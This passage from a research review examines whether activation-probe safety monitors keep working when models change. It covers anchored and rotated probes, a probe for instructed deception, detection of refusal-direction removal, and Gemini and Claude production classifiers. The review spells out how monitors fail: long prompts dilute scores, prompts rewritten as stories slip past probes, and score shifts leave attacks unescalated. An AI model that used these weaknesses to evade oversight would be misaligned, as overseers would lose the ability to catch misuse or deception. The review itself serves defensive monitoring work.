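There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same information in the same coordinates. They start from different random weights, and the theorem behind QuaRot implies that a model works equally well with its residual stream rotated in any direction. Their activation vectors also often differ in number of dimensions, in which case the old probe can't be applied directly to the new model.

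Probes can fail to transfer even between models whose activation vectors have the same length. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates and the same number of layers, but when Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes between them, the probes performed at chance. Tsatsos cites a related finding on models with planted backdoors, where a detection direction worked on other models with the same base but not on models with a different one.

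Attention heads also differ between families. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compared truthfulness scores from probes of individual heads in Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.10, which rose to 0.31 after a rotation that aligned the models. So the models share some of this information but arrange it differently.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported cosines below 0.02 between the probe directions of different models. In November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Cosines that low would not be very informative even if they were correct, since random directions in thousands of dimensions have cosines about as small.

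### How anchored probes avoid the problem

Anchored probes use only the angles between a prompt's activation and the activations of reference examples, called anchors, so the coordinates of two models do not have to match. Suppose a model with two coordinates gives two anchors the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new prompt the activation (3, 4). The cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so the angles are about 53 and 37 degrees. Another model, with three coordinates, gives the same anchors the activations (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) and the prompt (0, 8, 6). The angles are again 53 and 37 degrees, so a probe that takes only these angles as input gives the same score on both models.

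This works only if both models place the prompt in a similar position relative to the anchors, which has to be tested. Bakker and Louizos used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They took each model in turn as the target, trained probes on the other five, picked the probe that transferred best among those five, and applied it to the target without using any of the target's labels.

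For the safety test, each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated set of mostly harmful requests, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the probe had to predict the label from activations over the answer. Other probes predicted the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The mathematics test used a different pool of four models, and the probe had to predict after 128 tokens whether a solution would be correct.

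| Task | AUC, anchored probe on its own model | AUC, transferred probe | Above-chance AUC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, two options | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |

Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of their above-chance AUC on average. This holds for each group of tasks, but the two safety datasets average 85% only because a higher figure on Toxic-chat offsets a lower one on BeaverTails. Losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many positive examples a probe caught at a 10% false-positive rate, which is closer to how a monitor works in practice.

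Nearly all of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one target, Llama 3.2 3B. Transferred probes performed near chance on it, although a probe trained on the model itself did well. This model was also the least accurate at answering the questions. Similarly, a probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one had an AUC of 0.948 on MMLU, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model, while transfer in the other direction was near chance. Developers can therefore expect probes to transfer better to a more capable model than to a smaller one.

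In one test, the researchers hid the pairing between anchors and tried to recover it from distances alone. They got only 20.7% of the matches right, but the probes kept more than 90% of their AUC. The method therefore seems to rely on the broad arrangement of the anchors rather than on exact matches.

### Where anchored probes failed

Transfer was much less reliable on models outside the original pools. The mathematics column has only one entry because OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 were already in the pool for that task.

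| Target | Multiple choice | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.902 | 0.792 | 0.876 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.936 | 0.630 | 0.726 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.944 | 0.575 | 0.669 | 0.524 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' answers were unsafe, or between two and ten examples in a test set of 200 answers. A monitor is therefore harder to evaluate on a safer model, and a developer would need many more prompts to learn whether the transfer had worked.

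For gpt-oss on mathematics, the transferred probe performed close to chance, but a probe trained on gpt-oss itself had an AUC of about 0.785. The rule learned on other models could not reliably detect the information, even though the activations still contained it.

Changing the data along with the model lowered performance further. A probe and anchors from BeaverTails had an AUC of 0.651 on another model's Toxic-chat answers, while a probe and anchors from Toxic-chat had an AUC of 0.796 on another model's BeaverTails answers. The Toxic-chat data lay farther from the BeaverTails anchors than the BeaverTails data did from the Toxic-chat anchors, so anchors should probably resemble the monitored traffic.

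Anchored probes can also be used on updated versions of the same model. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusal data with LoRA and QLoRA, and also quantized them. Anchored probes that combined all layers lost less performance than standard probes, but those that used a single layer were less stable. The smaller loss makes sense if the operator runs the anchors through the updated model again, because any rotation that affects both the anchors and the prompts then cancels out.

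### Rotating the probe into the new model

The alternative is to estimate how the two sets of coordinates relate and convert the probe's weights. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, did this for all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair, they ran 600 neutral sentences through both models and fitted the rotation that best aligned the activations at 60% of each model's depth. The converted probe is still a single weighted sum, so it takes almost no compute to run.

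The best probes were mean-shift probes, the simplest kind, which use the difference between the two class averages as their weights and have no settings to tune. On XSTest, their AUC after transfer was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the target. On TruthfulQA, their AUC was 0.82, and they kept 86% of their above-chance AUC. A logistic regression can put heavy weight on coordinates that vary little in the source model, which helps there but may be useless in the target.

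Across four tasks, rotated probes had a median AUC at least 0.1 higher than anchored probes of the same type. With logistic regression, rotated probes caught 50.7% of unsafe XSTest prompts and anchored probes caught 6.2%. With mean-shift probes, the figures were 81.1% and 40.6%. The anchored method did worse partly because it joined the raw vectors of all layers, and the lengths of these vectors differ between architectures. Rescaling each layer before joining them raised the method's median AUC from 0.712 to 0.735.

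Probes transferred much less well when the label depended on the model's behaviour. One task was to predict whether the target model would change its answer to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Logistic probes trained on the target had an AUC of 0.82, and transferred ones had 0.62. On prompts where a user pushed against the right answer, almost all of the mean-shift probe's loss came from the two models behaving differently on the same prompt. Aligning the models' coordinates can't fix that, because the source model's labels are wrong for the target. A transferred probe for the model's own deception could have the same problem.

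Alpman and Altun also estimated how many labelled examples from the target model a new probe needs to match a transferred one. It needed 57 on a mathematics task, 21 on TruthfulQA and at most 4 on XSTest. If the original labelled prompts still exist, it is therefore usually better to run them through the new model and retrain the probe. Transfer is mainly useful when the data has been deleted or cannot be shared.

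*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports more promising results for transfer but worse results for rotation. Lee and Kondor used their own alignment method to move safety probes between models without target labels. The moved probes had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97, often as good as a new probe trained on 500 labels. Rotation levelled off at an average AUC below 0.75. Lee and Kondor's method needed a lot of text. For a Qwen model with 5,120 coordinates, the average AUC rose from 0.763 to 0.873 when the number of paired activations increased from about 5,000 to 76,000. Alpman and Altun tried their alternatives to rotation with at most 20,000 sentences, so more data might have narrowed the gap between those alternatives and rotation. The amount of data would not explain why rotation did so much worse for Lee and Kondor, and the two papers used different tasks and models. A developer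 should test both kinds of map on a small labelled sample before trusting either.

### Deception across families

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) applied the anchor idea to deception in three small models from different families: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. Nyoma had each model answer questions about 24 facts honestly and then lie about them as part of a role-playing game. The probes used the cosine similarities between a model's activations and its activations on 48 neutral prompts, all at a single layer. When the probes were trained on one family and tested on another, their AUCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. The mean fell to 0.821 when the test also replaced the role-playing game with a bluffing game.

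The prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones, so a probe might detect length instead of deception. Nyoma checked this by padding the honest prompts with filler. The AUC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the pairs with Phi-3 fell sharply or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUC dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the padding may have caused these failures.

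Even without this problem, a test that uses 24 facts and instructed lies is weak evidence about a model that deceives for its own reasons. Nyoma also standardized each model's inputs separately, on data that contained honest and deceptive answers to the same questions. A deployed monitor would encounter very few lies, so its inputs would be centred differently. The results suggest that some part of instructed lying looks similar across model families, but not that a developer could move a working deception monitor from one family to another.

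### One threshold for several families

Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) avoids the coordinate problem by measuring a quantity defined the same way in every model. It runs matched harmful and harmless prompts through a model and computes how far apart the two groups of activations are, in units of their spread (σ). A small distance suggests that somebody has removed the safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested it on 14 versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models.

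A threshold set using 13 of these models classified the remaining one correctly in 10 of 14 cases. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The measurements were also noisy, as the median confidence interval for a separation was 3.4σ wide, which is more than the difference between some of the intact and modified models below.

| Type of model | Separation | Direction compared with the original | Detected by |
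|---|---|---|---|
| Base models and some uncensored versions | 0.5–1.4σ | – | Separation |
| Llama 3.1, refusal direction removed | 3.33σ | Cosine 0.30 | Separation |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusal direction removed | 4.54σ | Cosine 0.84 | Direction |
| DarkIdol, fine-tuned to comply | 5.45σ | Preserved | Neither |

DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful requests, although its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts very clearly. A probe that filters incoming requests might work well on such a model, but this would not show whether the model still refuses, so a developer who receives a fine-tuned model has to test its behaviour as well. Across all 14 models, those with greater separation tended to comply less, but the correlation was only −0.55, and each model was tested on just 20 requests.

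The direction check compares a model with a trusted original, so it applies within a model family. Google's release of the scanner includes precomputed baselines for popular models. AMS uses only one number across families, the separation threshold, and it was right in fewer than three out of four cases.

### Targets with gates or learned sinks

Most of the models in these transfer tests use ordinary softmax attention. The exceptions are gpt-oss-20b, which has learned-sink attention, and Qwen3.5 9B, one of Alpman and Altun's six models, which combines gated attention with linear layers.

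Anchored probes for multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.944 on gpt-oss, so its learned sinks do not prevent transfer in general, but they could still have contributed to the failure on mathematics. Bakker and Louizos suggest another possible cause: gpt-oss, unlike the other targets in that test, sends each token through only a few of its many specialized subnetworks. Because gpt-oss also differs from the source models in training data and many other ways, one failure is not enough to identify the cause.

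Indirect evidence suggests that a residual-stream probe can move between an ordinary model and a gated hybrid such as Qwen3.5 if someone first aligns the two models' coordinates. In their first experiment, with four models, Alpman and Altun report a typical AUC of 0.990 for rotated probes on one set of prompt injections. Qwen3.5 was the source or target in half of the 12 model pairs, so transfer to and from it cannot have failed in every case.

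Choosing which layer to probe may be harder on the hybrid. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes on six models, including gpt-oss and Qwen3.5, and measured how well probes at each layer worked in new applications. The middle layer was best for gpt-oss, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4. For Qwen3.5, the middle layer's AUC was 0.08 below the best layer's, and the best layers came early. This result fits the prediction that a hybrid can move the best layer, but one model is not enough to show that full-attention layers are the cause. Alpman and Altun read every model at 60% of its depth, so their probes may have missed the best layers of Qwen3.5.

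All of these probes read the residual stream. None of the transfer tests tested a detector that reads attention weights, and anchors or rotations of the residual stream would not help such a detector on a model that no longer has attention sinks.

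## What developers report about monitors in use

Google and Anthropic both use activation monitors on their commercial models and have published how they built them. Neither has published a test of an unchanged monitor before and after a model update, but their reports describe what the monitors read and how much testing a new version gets.

All of these monitors were trained on labelled examples and take the model's internal vectors as input. None uses sink scores or other attention weights. They would therefore still have an input if a redesign removed attention sinks, but the directions they rely on could change.

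### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use activations from a single layer, halfway through the model. Google used the findings when it deployed such probes in the public versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but the researchers wanted to train on short prompts because training on long ones is much more expensive. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 1.5 in a 200-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the request.

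An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to emphasize, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh a few important ones. The researchers therefore tried designs that use the highest scores. MultiMax applies several scoring rules, takes the highest token score under each, and adds those scores together. The rolling design computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average.

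| Probe design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

MultiMax probably flags so many long harmless prompts because they contain more windows that could score too high. If one harmless window in a million does, a prompt with 20 separate windows has a 0.002% chance of a false alarm, while one with 90,000 has an 8.6% chance. Training on long prompts avoided both problems but cost 22 times as much.

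Gemini didn't change in these tests, but the result matters for updates because a new model may accept longer prompts than the one it replaces. A probe that worked up to the old limit could fail on longer prompts, even if every activation coordinate still represented the same thing.

Probes that keep the highest score may also be more sensitive to massive activations than probes that average over a long prompt, because averaging dilutes an extreme value at the first token. If an update changed that value so that the first token scored highest on every prompt, a MultiMax probe could flag every prompt. This is a prediction, and a developer could prevent the problem by leaving out the first token.

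Kramár and colleagues also trained their designs on Gemma 2 9B, using 12 public datasets. The ordinary attention probe, which had missed most long attacks on Gemini, was among the best on Gemma. A developer who moves to a new model may therefore need to choose the probe's design again as well as retrain it. The researchers don't describe what Google does with its probes when a new version of Gemini comes out.

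### Pairing a probe with a language model

A probe can leave the difficult cases to a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues did this with two thresholds. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model instructed to look for cyberattacks.

Using a probe and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either one alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of sending every prompt to Flash. The error margins overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. The researchers write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their main table its weighted error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash.

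The language model, Flash, is particularly useful against disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, Flash missed 21% of them, while the rolling probe missed 42%.

### Anthropic's probes, from study to production

Anthropic had studied the same problem in 2025. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the inputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computation required. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to reduce this with classifiers that reuse the main model's own computation. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked about biological weapons.

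A linear probe that kept a running average of token scores did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer did about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much. The retrained layer has the same weakness as a probe, because its input changes whenever any layer below it changes.

Some of the test attacks came from people who had tried to break Claude 3.5 models, while the probes read the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. A developer can therefore reuse a library of attack prompts by running it through each new model. Reusing the library is harder for a monitor that also reads answers, because the new model will write different answers.

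The researchers measured detection only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because ordinary AUC doesn't reliably reflect performance at strict thresholds. Their measure is better suited to production, but like AUC, it doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed the approach into a production system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores the conversation as the model writes its answer. During training, the researchers averaged these scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger the probe. They also gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, because training would otherwise have penalized it for treating the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless.

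This probe combines the activations of every layer, which worked better than using fewer layers. In the paper's example, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, so the probe has 188,416 weights. It would not fit a successor with 50 layers.

In the production system, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

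final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tried the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring traffic without blocking it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a separate test, attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4 uses.

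The experimental probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the production probe uses activations from Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. This strongly suggests that Anthropic trained new probe weights, although Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't describe doing so. They also don't report how well the Sonnet 4 probe works on Sonnet 4.5, which would have been the most informative test for a developer deciding whether to retrain.

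### How a shift in scores affects a two-stage system

A second stage protects users from many of the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't escalate. In the earlier example, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless traffic and 3 for harmful traffic. A threshold that escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges escalates 92% of harmful ones, so the other 8% don't reach the second stage.

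If an update lowers every score by 1, the probe escalates 0.5% of harmless exchanges and 66% of harmful ones. The system costs less to run and refuses fewer requests, so the failure looks like an improvement. If an update raises every score by 1 instead, the probe escalates 27.5% of harmless exchanges. This gives the second stage five times as much work, which an operator would notice from the computing bill.

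The escalation rate is therefore a useful warning sign that needs no labels, as long as the traffic stays similar. An operator could rule out a change in traffic by comparing the two models on the same stored conversations.

Anthropic's system also uses the probe's score in the final decision. If the probe's score for an escalated exchange falls by 1, the final score falls by 0.55, even if the second classifier is working perfectly. After an update, Anthropic would have to check both the escalation threshold and the threshold for the final score.

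### What Anthropic tests with each release

Anthropic has since extended its probes to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was introducing probes to flag misuse in real time, and SC Media described them as specific to cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described a similar two-stage system, in which a probe screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and a language-model classifier examines what the probe escalates.

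Anthropic tested these safeguards again for Fable 5.1. In the main coverage test, Anthropic scored each model with its own safeguards, and Fable 5.1's flagged every harmful example. Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to complete hacking tasks, with up to 400 calls to the protected model. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Outside testers included Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs, which ran over 6,700 prompts.

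These tests are good evidence that the whole system worked on the new model, but they can't show whether the old probe would have worked too. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the cyber safeguards whether it retrained the probe. The rules also changed to let Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code. A fall in blocked requests could therefore come from the new rules, a better classifier or a shift in the probe's scores.

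To measure how often the safeguards blocked vulnerability research, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. If the probes selected that traffic, the sample would contain few of the requests they tend to miss, so the test could miss them too. A developer who retests a probe needs some examples from another source, such as outside attackers or a random sample of traffic.

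Developers also use probes to find personal data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained probes for the Japanese company Rakuten using only synthetic text, because real personal data is sensitive. Privacy probes lost the most accuracy in Duan's tests, so probes like these are worth checking early after fine-tuning.

### Attention in released models

Several developers of open models have already moved away from ordinary softmax attention. DeepSeek-V4 and gpt-oss use learned sinks, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 are gated hybrids, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses gated attention in a minority of its layers.

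Operators can't tell from a version number how much a model has changed. Llama 3.1 8B kept the layers and coordinates of Llama 3 8B closely enough for a frozen probe to rank prompts as before, but the probe would be miscalibrated. Qwen3.5 replaced softmax attention in most of Qwen3's layers. After that upgrade, an operator would need to train a new probe or align the two models' coordinates, and a detector based on attention sinks would lose most of its inputs.

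Anyone can check an open model's attention mechanism in its published code, but closed developers publish very little. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture and parameter count of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Even in their study of probes, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld the architectural details of their largest model "for commercial reasons" and gave only illustrative costs for some methods.

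As a result, the best-documented monitors in service run on models whose attention mechanisms are largely secret, and there is no comparable public record of monitoring for the models whose changes to attention are best documented. Anthropic's probes have succeeded on successive Claude models, but outsiders don't know whether any of those models adopted gated attention, so this success can't show that probes survive it.

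### The cost of checking every release

Retesting has to keep pace with releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9, twelve weeks before the card for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in between.

Training a new probe takes relatively little computation. Kramár and colleagues used only 3,175 training examples and stored the activations on disk, so they could try many probes without running Gemini again. A new model needs new activations, but collecting them for short prompts also takes little computation.

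Testing takes more compute. The harmless long-context test set for Gemini has 812 prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens, so running it once means processing over 730 million tokens. Developers have to repeat the run for each new model because they can't reuse the old model's activations.

Testing with human attackers is harder to scale. If a developer released four models in seven weeks, repeating Anthropic's 1,736 hours of attacks for each model would take 6,944 hours, or about 25 people working full time. Repeating the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1 for each would take about one person. A developer could reserve the larger effort for a new type of monitor or a major redesign and use the smaller one for ordinary releases.

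Resetting a strict threshold also takes more data than the research suggests. Shire and Kim could reset a threshold with 1,000 harmless prompts because they allowed 1% false positives. At Anthropic's overall flag rate of 0.05%, 1,000 prompts would produce half a flag on average, and it would take about 200,000 to produce 100 flags. A large developer has enough traffic for this, but a small company running an open model may not. The escalation threshold is easier to check, since 1,000 prompts at a flag rate of 5.5% would produce 55 flags.

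In the bell-curve example, the shift that multiplied a 1% false-positive rate by 9 would multiply a 0.05% rate by 22 if the probe made the decision alone. A second classifier would reduce the effect.

### Rules on retesting

A search found no law, safety framework or evaluator's standard that specifically requires developers to retest an activation monitor after changing the model. The closest requirements are general duties. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework covers risk assessment and mitigation, and Anthropic engages outside evaluators under it. A developer that relies on a monitor as a mitigation would have a reason to show that the monitor still works, but this is weaker than a requirement to run a particular test.

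The triggers in such frameworks are also poorly suited to this problem. Anthropic's framework sorts the cyber risk of a new model into two tiers. A model in the first tier can assist with known attack techniques but depends on people for large operations. A model in the second can run large operations by itself and develop new methods. The tiers help determine which protections Anthropic must build before a broad release.

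A monitor can fail even when the model's capabilities stay the same. For example, rotating the residual stream with QuaRot would make a frozen probe useless, but the model would stay in the same capability tier and its answers would barely change. A retesting rule would therefore have to cover any change to the weights, number format or attention mechanism, whether or not it makes the model more capable.
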